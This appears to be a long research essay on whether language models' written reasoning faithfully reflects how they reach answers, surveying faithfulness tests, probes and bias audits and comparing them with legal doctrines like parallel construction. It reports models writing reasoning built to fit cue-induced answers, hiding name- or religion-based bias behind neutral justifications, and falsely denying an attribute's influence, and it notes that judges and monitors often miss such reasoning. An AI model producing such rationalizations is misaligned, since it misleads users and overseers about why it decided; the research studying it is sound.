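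Researchers could test how settled an early answer is by keeping the cue in the prompt and replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning that favours another option. Linzmayer and Elhadad's reverse transplant was close to this test, but it used reasoning from runs in which the model had resisted the cue. A stricter test would use the questions on which a probe had predicted, before any reasoning, that the model would follow the cue.

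## How accurately can a single piece of reasoning be classified?

Most of the experiments so far measure rates, such as how often a cue changes a model's answers. But someone deciding whether to trust an answer usually has just one response. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats judging a single response as a separate problem, in which a detector gets a question and one chain of thought and must label the reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

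Knowing how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful doesn't help much in classifying a single response. If 25% of a model's responses contain unfaithful reasoning, calling every response faithful will be right 75% of the time but catch none of the unfaithful ones. A useful detector has to find something that differs from one response to the next.

### Tests that edit the reasoning

Many researchers look for that difference by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes too. Most such tests date from 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four of them on a large Anthropic model:

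- They cut the reasoning off early and made the model answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and had the model continue.
- They replaced all the reasoning with dots.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task was to find what share of the whole population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. It was evidently using the written steps, because when its reasoning contained 20% instead of 24%, it calculated 6%. That wasn't an option, and it chose 4.67%.

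If cutting or corrupting the stated reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have reached the answer without it. If rewording the reasoning changes the answer but not the reasoning's meaning, the model may have been relying on something in the exact wording that a reader would miss.

The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models scored as less faithful on most tasks, and models scored as less faithful on easier sums. Both results would make sense if models don't need their written steps for questions they find easy. Not needing the steps is different from misreporting how the answer was reached. Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and didn't regard any of them as conclusive.

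Later researchers added the step-removal test, which deletes one step at a time. The version in FaithCoT-Bench averages how far each deletion moves the probability of the model's answer:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer, given all the steps) − P(answer, given all the steps except step i)|

Here T is the number of steps, and the sum runs over all of them. If deleting each of three steps in turn changes the probability by 5, 30 and 10 percentage points, the score is 0.15. A higher score is meant to indicate more faithful reasoning.

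Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied tests like these to 14 models answering medical questions. Corrupting the reasoning typically left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model uses its reasoning but corrects the corrupted parts, so they also edited the questions, for example by changing a patient's age or replacing "mild" with "severe", and checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change. In 72.9% of these cases, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. They conclude that the reasoning is largely decorative.

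Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model might leave out a patient's new age because the age doesn't affect the answer. When the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B kept writing about the acute kind. That reasoning is careless, but it may accurately reflect how the model misread the question.

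Researchers still use these tests to measure progress. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, train models to rely more on their written reasoning and prevent them from looking back at the question directly while they write the final answer. They report that faithfulness improved by an average of 37% over the best earlier methods, and their main measures include early answering and replacing the reasoning with dots. The technique could stop a model from copying a user's guess when it writes the final answer, but it wouldn't help if the guess had already biased the reasoning steps. Their definition would count such reasoning as faithful because the guess affected the answer only through the text.

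### Testing the tests

To check whether these tests work, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produced some by giving two copies of a model different false facts. Suppose one copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good test should score each copy's own explanation above the other copy's, and guessing would get this right half the time.

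Zaman and Srivastava tried this with two small models on four kinds of task. No test beat guessing in every case. Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on fact-checking questions, but only 28% for Gemma on the same questions. Rewording was the most consistent test, but it was right only 51% to 61% of the time.

The false facts didn't always take hold, especially in a task about analogies, so some of the explanations may have had the wrong label. The researchers also wrote the explanations for the main experiment themselves. But Angdembay and colleagues cite a 2026 study with similar results. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, found that related tests did worse than chance on cases built to have a known answer.

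### What human readers call unfaithful

Shen and colleagues instead asked people to label real responses. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 378 questions covering logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning then read each response and labelled the reasoning unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, or if it had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. They discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. The public version of the collection has about 1,300 labelled responses.

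The two readers agreed closely by the end, but neither could see how a model had reached its answer. About 58% of their "unfaithful" labels were for breaks in the logic rather than apparent rationalization. The most common fault was a skipped step, and a model can skip a step in its text while reporting the rest of its reasoning accurately.

One of the published labels is hard to defend. When asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, that its meaning has stayed the same, and that it therefore never stood for anything. The readers marked this as unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but it doesn't seem to overturn anything.

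These labels are judgements about how the text looks, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. If a model copied a user's correct guess and wrote a clean derivation to match, the readers would probably call the derivation faithful.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors with the readers' labels, and models acting as judges matched the labels best. The judges often did worse on responses from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini than on those from the two smaller models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning, which may be part of the explanation. But their measure, F1, also tends to fall when unfaithful cases are rarer. On algebra, the best judge's score fell from 73 for Qwen to 42 for Gemini, while the score for random guessing fell from 41 to 14.

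### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues checked the detectors again, separating responses with right answers from those with wrong ones. They found that the collection's documentation had mixed up the codes for the two groups, and its maintainers corrected the error in July 2026.

The readers labelled the reasoning unfaithful in 45% of the wrong answers but only 14% of the right ones. Predicting unfaithful reasoning whenever the answer is wrong therefore gives an AUROC of 0.696, at least as high as that of any automatic test in the audit. This method requires the answer key, but it shows that a detector can score fairly well by identifying wrong answers, without detecting anything about faithfulness.

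Looking at right and wrong answers separately removes that advantage. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judge's figures cover all 1,303 responses that Angdembay and colleagues used, and the others cover the 633 for which every test was available.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
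| Knowing the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It read the question, the options and the whole response, but not the correct answer, and gave a score from 0 to 100. It was the only detector that did better than just checking whether the answer was wrong.

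On wrong answers, none of the automatic tests did detectably better than chance. The judge did, but its score of 0.679 partly reflects differences between the four models and the four subjects. Within each model's responses, it scored between 0.60 and 0.66. Counting unsupported steps worked somewhat on right answers, but mostly because longer responses have more of them. The share of unsupported steps did no better than chance.

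Even an AUROC of 0.830 is too low to settle a single case. It roughly corresponds to catching 75% of unfaithful responses while wrongly flagging 25% of faithful ones. At the rate the readers found, about 140 of 1,000 right answers would have unfaithful reasoning. The judge would flag 105 of those and 215 of the faithful ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The difference between right and wrong answers may partly come from the labelling. Angdembay and colleagues think the readers probably knew which answers were right, which could have made them more suspicious of the wrong ones. They found the same pattern with a separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness, but that label matches the more detailed codes 96% of the time, so it isn't much of an independent check.

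The labels have also changed between versions. In the version they used, 69% of the unfaithful labels were on wrong answers, compared with 52% in Shen and colleagues' paper. With those earlier counts, predicting the label only from whether the answer was wrong would have scored only about 0.64. The later version has more labelled responses, but the number of right answers with unfaithful reasoning fell from 185 to 107.

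### Why step removal points the wrong way

An AUROC of 0.349 means that, given one faithful and one unfaithful response, the step-removal test ranks the unfaithful one as more faithful about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Suppose two models each write three steps that end in answer B. One of them can solve the problem unaided. With all three steps, it gives B a 98% probability. If you delete a step, it can usually work out the missing part again, so the probability falls only to 95%, 90% or 96%, depending on the step. The average drop is about 4 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.04.

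The other model can't solve the problem and wrote its steps to fit B. It starts at 95% for B, but only the steps support that answer, so deleting one lowers the figure to 60%, 45% or 75%, depending on which step is deleted. The average change is 35 points, which gives a score of 0.35. On this test, the constructed reasoning therefore scores as much more faithful than the genuine solution.

Angdembay and colleagues propose this explanation, and their averages fit it. Among right answers, the score averaged 0.230 for reasoning the readers judged faithful and 0.405 for reasoning they judged to be rationalization. The same reversal appeared in responses to maths problems with a planted cue, where the AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that their design made this likely, because the genuine solutions all came from problems the models had solved without a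 cue.

The result may also depend on whether the cue is still in the prompt during the test. If the prompt includes the user's view that the answer is B, a model can get B from that when a step is missing, and the score will be low. Angdembay and colleagues describe computing the score from the question, the options and the reasoning, so the steps would be the only support for an answer the model couldn't reach itself.

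Inverting the score doesn't give a good detector either. It would reach an AUROC of only 0.651 overall, and it would penalize models for using their written steps on hard problems. Faithful reasoning that led to wrong answers had an average score of 0.371, nearly as high as the average for apparent rationalizations. Step removal seems to measure how much an answer depends on the text, which is useful but doesn't show why the model wrote that text.

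### What a model judge can notice

The judge's score of 0.782 measures how well it agrees with two human readers. Its instructions described much the same faults the readers were looking for, such as steps that don't support the answer, so it may just have noticed the same visible flaws. The score doesn't show how well it would detect a flawless derivation written to fit a cue.

Judges can also miss errors that were inserted deliberately. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with an illogical one. When three models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) saw the solution up to the altered step and had to judge whether that step followed, they caught 83% to 95% of the errors. They also rejected 10% to 30% of the original, sound steps.

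The judges did much worse with whole solutions. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of those without one. They found the exact step with the error only 56% to 68% of the time. They also scored incomplete solutions too generously, giving an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness after the researchers had deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution.

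Mittal and Arike call both abilities "judging faithfulness", but a reader can check logic and completeness without knowing where an answer came from. Judges disagree even about whether a text acknowledges a cue, which is much easier to see than whether the cue produced the answer. Newer judges may do better at all these tasks, but newer models may write constructed reasoning with fewer noticeable flaws.

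### Detectors trained on a model's activations

Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the human labels, using activations from Llama and Qwen. This differs from training probes on planted cues because nobody knows what produced the labelled answers. For Llama, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on new responses with wrong answers, where the automatic tests had failed. For Qwen, a probe reached 0.70 on right answers. The probes gave no statistically clear result for Llama's right answers or Qwen's wrong ones.

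A probe trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, and vice versa. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the two groups may involve different kinds of unfaithfulness, but the samples are too small to be sure. Llama had only 26 right answers with unfaithful reasoning, and Qwen had 48.

On Llama's wrong answers, the probe and the judge gave almost unrelated scores. Averaging the two raised the AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70, although the true gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.19. The probe's information must have been in the text rather than hidden inside the model, because the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread the question and the finished response, so a better reader might be able to find it too.

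With so few labelled examples, researchers often create their own training data. The simplest way is to tell a model the answer and ask for convincing reasoning that leads to it. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven open models, and probes could distinguish the results from genuine solutions for all seven. But when they applied Llama's probe to the human-labelled wrong answers, its AUROC averaged 0.431 across the model's layers. On right answers, the probes for Llama and Qwen averaged 0.557 and 0.517, neither clearly better than chance (0.5).

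They also trained probes on responses from their cue experiment, such as the derivation of B in the algebra problem. Llama's probe averaged 0.616 on the human-labelled wrong answers, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. It averaged 0.555 on the right answers, which could be chance. For Qwen, training on maths problems gave 0.484 on wrong answers and training on logic questions gave 0.553, but the second result was exploratory and only just statistically significant.

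Reasoning written to order therefore seems a poor substitute for reasoning that a cue has influenced. Perhaps a model told to be convincing writes in a recognizable way, and a probe learns to detect that. A developer could train such a probe, get excellent results on similar examples and wrongly expect it to work on ordinary responses.

Llama's probe worked on wrong answers even though every cue-induced example in its training data ended in a right one. To check whether it was just detecting hard questions, Angdembay and colleagues trained another probe on the questions alone. That probe averaged 0.413, so difficulty probably isn't the explanation. They suggest that in both groups the displayed reasoning may not have produced the answer the model would have reached by itself, but they haven't shown this for the human-labelled cases.

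The repeat runs showed that chance may explain some of the cue-induced examples. When the researchers used only the 47 examples from problems that Llama had failed on every attempt, the average was 0.596, close to the original result. With so few examples, though, this could be due to chance.

The human labels also make a probe's failure to transfer hard to interpret. A probe that disagrees with the labels may have learned the wrong thing, or it may be detecting constructed reasoning that the readers missed. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on new responses, including correct derivations with no visible flaws, for which repeated runs had shown whether a cue changed the answer.

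## What can be done when nobody knows which cue was at work?

Researchers who plant a cue know what to look for, and the judges in *Murray* knew that agents had broken into the warehouse. Someone reading a model's answer usually doesn't know which influence to check for. The prompt may contain a dozen details that could have swayed the model, or the wording of the question may have done so. Defendants have a similar problem when investigators hide how they found the evidence.

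### Parallel construction

In August 2013, Reuters reported on the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that passes tips from wiretaps, informants, intelligence intercepts and a database of phone records to police around the country. According to documents Reuters obtained, federal agents learned to "recreate" the trail of an investigation to hide where a tip came from. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) examines the practice using records from 95 criminal cases, 24 interviews and several hundred pages of government documents.

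A staged traffic stop is one of the best-documented methods. A federal agent asks a state trooper to look out for a certain car, sometimes without saying why. The trooper follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, which rarely takes long, then pulls it over and asks to search it. If the driver refuses, the trooper can have a dog sniff the car, and if the dog smells drugs, he can search without permission. He can then write an accurate report of the violation, the dog and the drugs without mentioning the tip.

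Speeding is a legitimate reason to stop a car, but it doesn't explain why the trooper was following this one. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a traffic violation justifies a stop whatever other motive the officer has. As Human Rights Watch points out, the Court didn't consider whether an earlier unlawful investigation could taint the stop.

Investigators can also obtain the same evidence twice. Under a programme called Hemisphere, DEA agents searched an enormous collection of AT&T call records and, according to a government presentation, could then subpoena the records they had found. The subpoena would produce genuine records, but the agents knew which ones to request only because of the earlier search. The FBI made local police departments promise to use "additional and independent investigative means" to keep its phone-tracking devices secret. The evidence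 police find by those means isn't independent in the sense Holmes meant if they learned where to look from the device.

Officials defend parallel construction mainly as a way to protect their sources. A 1983 government document proposed helping drug agencies develop their own evidence as a "firebreak" between court cases and secret intelligence. DEA training documents, which the journalist CJ Ciaramella obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, similarly argue that agents must protect intelligence methods if they want to keep using the results. Derek Maltz, a former head of the Special Operations Division, told Human Rights Watch that its staff try to do the right thing "100 percent of the time". Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked there, said the division acted legally but thought the public should worry about how much the law allows.

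This defence is partly sound, because some hidden sources, such as an informant or a court-ordered wiretap, are lawful and don't taint the evidence. The government can also appeal to the independent source rule, but that rule requires a judge to decide whether an unlawful search led to the lawful one, which the judge can't do without knowing about the first search. If an unlawful wiretap led the trooper to the car, the stop isn't independent of the wiretap, even if the driver was speeding. Human Rights Watch objects that agencies that hide their methods are deciding for themselves whether those methods are legal.

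Some cases came to light by accident, through evidence from outside the official account. In New Mexico, an officer mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without knowing he was being recorded. A man convicted in Arizona did not learn that the DEA had requested his traffic stop until records later surfaced in a California court. In another New Mexico case, defence lawyers used bus station security videos to allege that an agent had secretly searched luggage during a layover before asking a passenger for permission to search his bag.

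Nobody outside the government knows how common the practice is. A senior DEA official told Reuters that the government used it every day, and Human Rights Watch considers that possible. Its researchers searched for terms like "wall stop" and found dozens of court opinions describing such stops. But courts don't publish every opinion, many defendants plead guilty before a judge examines the stop, and the government doesn't seem to think it has to tell defendants about the practice. The published cases are also ones in which somebody discovered the concealment, so they show little about how often it succeeds.

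A pattern across many stops can reveal what no single stop does. Suppose most troopers find drugs in 5% of the cars they search, but one trooper finds them in 80% of the 50 cars he searches. Each of his reports may look proper, but he is almost certainly getting tips. Researchers can look for similar patterns in a model's answers.

### Asking the question both ways

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on factual comparisons without planting a cue. They asked each question twice, swapping the two things compared, so the correct answer was yes to one version and no to the other.

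For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one of them, it correctly reasoned that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these answers could easily miss that the model had changed its standard.

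The researchers asked each question ten times. They classified a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The table shows the results for some of the models, the newest from 2025.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs, out of 4,834 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
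| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These figures don't measure how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful in general. The questions were about fairly obscure things, and the test catches only strong cases of one kind of bias. Some flagged pairs may also contain ambiguous questions. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which could account for many of the pairs flagged in the most consistent models.

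The hidden influence here seems to be a tendency to favor one answer, yes or no, for a particular type of question. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on activations from before the model started to reason predicted about two-thirds of the variation in how often it said yes to different types of question. But Arcuschin and colleagues could detect a problem without knowing about this tendency, because the answers contradicted each other.

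A contradiction doesn't prove that the reasoning was constructed. The researchers acknowledge that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls the wrong release date for a film and reasons correctly from it, its reasoning may be faithful but mistaken. In 52% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts but not the argument. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning because the model gave the right fact for one version of the question and the wrong one for the other. But they had selected pairs in which the model usually got one version right and the other wrong, so they would expect that pattern even without motivated reasoning.

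The evidence is stronger when the model keeps its facts but changes its argument, because differences in recall can't explain the change. This happened in 18% of the unfaithful pairs in the typical model.

Sometimes a careful reader can spot a problem without a second version of the question. In a separate test on hard maths problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, then said that "careful examination" had ruled out every n above 1. The answer was right, but the model hadn't shown any such examination.

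### Changing only the name

Many decisions can't be checked by asking the reverse question. An employer who asks a model whether to interview someone can instead change a detail that shouldn't matter.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with the names on résumés. They told models not to discriminate and found little bias with simple prompts. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning.

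Macar and colleagues used the same prompts to find out how a name affects the reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B screen candidates for a mid-level IT job, using eight résumés on which its decisions varied from run to run. They gave each résumé four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man, and generated 500 responses for each version. They grouped similar sentences and had the model continue from points just before and just after them, to measure how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

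Some effects were easy to understand. On one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it made clear that this wasn't a final hiring decision. Others were surprising. Noting that a candidate spoke both English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points on one résumé. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points on another, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about a point on four others. A reader may not be able to tell whether a written objection raised or lowered the chance of an interview.

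The name affected which points the model raised. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man, though the correlation across many kinds of sentence was only 0.25. A model can find a fair objection to nearly any résumé, just as a trooper can eventually catch nearly any driver breaking a traffic rule.

Macar and colleagues estimate that, on average, 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came from differences in which sentences appeared. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The estimate may be too high because it relies on correlations. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a rejection, but it only reports a decision that the earlier text produced. If the analysis included such sentences, they would appear to transmit the name's effect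 even though they didn't affect the decision.

An employer could remove the names, but other details may carry the same information. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones, and found bias. They had more success changing the model's activations, by finding the directions associated with race and gender and setting each to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This reduced the bias to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The method works only on attributes that someone has thought to neutralise, and it requires access to the model's internals.

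### Searching for unknown influences

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences. They tested seven models on job, loan and university applications:

1. They had a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest attributes that might affect decisions. It didn't see the tested model's answers.
2. For each attribute, they had a model write two versions of an application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reversed it.
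3. They asked the tested model to decide on both versions, and counted how often its decision changed in each direction.
4. They used another model to check whether the reasoning cited the attribute in those cases, and dropped any attribute that it cited more than 30% of the time.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 loans. That is strong evidence of bias, but it doesn't show which applicants benefited.

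The search found the familiar effects of race and gender, and others that earlier researchers hadn't looked for, including those of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes without saying so, and the search caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It also correctly left out all 40 biases that they had told a model to state openly.

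The search can still miss a lot. It tests only attributes that a language model suggests, so it won't find an influence that neither a person nor a model would suggest. It also looks only for a net effect. If an attribute helps 50 applicants and hurts 50 others, the effects cancel out, even though the attribute changed how the model treated 100 people.

The rule about citing attributes also means the search can miss a bias that the model denies. If a model writes that an applicant's ethnicity is "irrelevant to financial underwriting", the search counts ethnicity as cited, even if it changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such statements, which is partly why the search reported few hidden biases for it. Arcuschin and colleagues call it the most transparent of the seven models, but a false denial is not transparent. It is similar to a model mentioning a professor's opinion and then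 claiming to have reached the same answer independently.

### When any change can alter the answer

A model may also change its answer simply because the question was edited, whatever the edit was about. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. Someone who tried only the first edit might have concluded that the model was unusually sensitive to gender.

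One recommended check is to compare every edit with a harmless one that changes about as many words. When this check was applied to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. It did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Equal rates of change don't rule out a bias, however. Suppose that, out of 100 decisions, rewording turns 7 approvals into rejections and 7 rejections into approvals, while changing the applicant's gender turns 14 rejections into approvals and no approvals into rejections. Each edit changes 14 decisions, but only the changes from the gender edit consistently favour one group. Yang and colleagues also recommend measuring the direction of the changes when researchers have reason to expect a particular direction.

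The searches for bias in job and loan decisions did check which way the decisions shifted, so random instability is less likely to explain their results. A comparison with harmless edits would still be useful, because an extra sentence of any kind might make an application look more complete.

A user can try some of this without special tools, by starting a new conversation and asking the question the other way round or without their own opinion. If the answer changes, the user has a reason to distrust it, though the change could be random variation. An unchanged answer rules out very little, because a detail the user didn't change may have influenced it. Neither method can detect an influence that is present in both prompts, such as a hidden instruction from the company running the chatbot.

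### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can change a prompt and compare the answers even if the developer reveals nothing about how the model works. But they have to read the model's reasoning to know whether it acknowledged an influence, and many newer models show only a summary. Arcuschin and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison questions because the company doesn't publish their reasoning.

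The full reasoning may mention a cue that a summary leaves out. Similarly, the chains of thought that Young searched often contained words about a cue that the final answers left out. Without the original text, outsiders also can't restart a model partway through its reasoning, as Macar and colleagues did with the résumés.

Even the full text isn't always enough. Barez and colleagues distinguish failures that researchers can find by changing the prompt from failures where the written reasoning is coherent and consistent, so researchers can find them only by looking inside the model.

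Defendants who suspect parallel construction face a harder version of this problem, since they can't rerun the investigation. Human Rights Watch found that prosecutors often dismiss defendants' requests for information as speculative, or argue that an intelligence agency isn't part of the prosecution team, so they don't have to ask it for information. The defendant then needs evidence of a hidden source to get the records that would reveal one. The organisation wants Congress to require full disclosure of how an investigation began, with special procedures for classified material.

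Developers could similarly let independent auditors read a model's full reasoning in confidence, which would show how often the reasoning mentions an influence that the summary leaves out. But an auditor who read the full reasoning behind the rejected loan might still find only a concern about debt. To discover that religion mattered, someone would have to change the religion in the application and run it again.

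## How well do the courts' tests carry over to models?

The main legal tests have rough counterparts among the experiments on models, but no pair matches exactly.

| Legal test | Nearest experiment | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: did what officers saw lead them to seek the warrant? | Probes and attribution graphs, which look inside the model | A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Attribution graphs come closer, but they explain only some prompts. |
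| Redaction: does the application still justify the search without the tainted facts? | Transplant test | A court compares the edited text with a legal standard. The transplant test measures whether the text sways the model, and the cue may have shaped that text. |
| Inevitable discovery: would lawful means certainly have found the evidence? | Repeated runs without the cue | The runs give a rate, which may be far from certainty. Some courts also want a lawful search already under way, and a model has no equivalent. |
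| Attenuation: has the link to the unlawful act become too weak to matter? | Measuring the cue's effect along the text | Time and intervening events can weaken taint. A cue's effect can grow with every sentence. |
| A record made before exposure | An answer that researchers log before they show the cue | The log shows what the model answered then, not how it reached its later answer. |
| A shielded team | A fresh copy of the model that never sees the cue | The copy has the same training and makes the same mistakes. Its agreement doesn't show how the first copy got its answer. |

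The courts' redaction test and its counterpart for models match less closely than they seem to. A court that edits an affidavit is testing validity, as is someone who ignores the user's guess and checks whether the algebra still justifies B. The transplant test is closer to the literal reading of *Murray*, which concerns what influenced a particular magistrate. A researcher can repeat the transplant test on the same model a hundred times, as if giving the edited application to one magistrate whose memory is wiped each time.

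*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written text rather than bypassing it. On this definition, the text is complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer beyond what the text provides. Reasoning biased by a user's guess can meet this condition and still mislead, because a reader can't see the guess's influence in it.

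Researchers can use probes to look inside a model, which courts can't do with an officer, but they still have to show that what they find affected the model's output. Even if a probe shows that a model reached its answer before writing its reasoning, that reasoning can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. Similarly, an officer who decides on Monday to get a warrant and writes down his reasons on Tuesday may be reporting them honestly.

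### Earlier comparisons

Legal scholars have applied other legal rules to machine explanations. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping considers US government agencies that might use a model's chain of thought to explain their decisions. Under the Supreme Court precedent *Chenery I*, agencies generally can't defend a decision with reasons they come up with afterward. Ping concludes that a model's explanation should describe the steps the model actually took.

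This is the demand for faithfulness in legal terms. In one way *Chenery* fits models better than *Murray* does, because it concerns stated reasons rather than evidence. But the rule, as Ping describes it, concerns when the agency gave its reasons. A model writes its chain of thought before its final answer, so reasoning built to fit an answer would pass a test of timing.

Babic and Cohen (2024) discuss laws that would make organisations explain automated decisions. One Canadian bill called for "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". According to a review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explanation software typically uses a second, simpler algorithm to produce a plausible reason afterwards, not a true account of why the first system decided as it did. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*,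 trace the demand for explanations to the role of reason-giving in law, and see a persistent gap between that demand and what machine learning can deliver. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) instead applies a faithfulness test to legal reasoning, altering the authority that a model cites to see whether the model's answer depends on it.

The closest parallel is in philosophy, where having a good reason for a belief is distinguished from holding the belief for that reason. Philosophers call the second the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated argument that does show the client is innocent. But the crimes were so grisly that the argument alone could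 never have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer holds his belief only because of the cards. For constructed reasoning, Goldman's view seems the better guide. The lawyer can offer the jury a sound argument, but he would be mistaken if he told them it had convinced him.

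### What happened and what would have happened

Marshall Swain tried to rescue Lehrer's verdict with a counterfactual theory. Very roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it, or would have caused it had the actual cause been absent. His theory resembles the inevitable discovery doctrine and the argument that a model's reasoning is fine because the model would have reached B without the user's guess.

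Joseph Tolliver objects to Swain's theory with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long each swing takes. She could also have calculated the length from the time. Tolliver argues that Swain's theory therefore counts her belief about the time as a basis for her belief about the length, although she reasoned from the length to the time.

Claude's trigonometry problem has the same structure. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, and dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.8. The model wrote the multiplication, but it had started from the user's 4 and divided. Knowing that it could have started from 0.8 wouldn't show whether it did.

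This limits what researchers gain from rerunning a model. They can learn what it tends to do without the cue far more reliably than a judge can guess what officers would have done. But in *Murray*, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the unlawful entry had any effect in producing the warrant. Reruns come closer to the Georgia court's more forgiving reading, under which officers pass if they would have applied for the warrant anyway.

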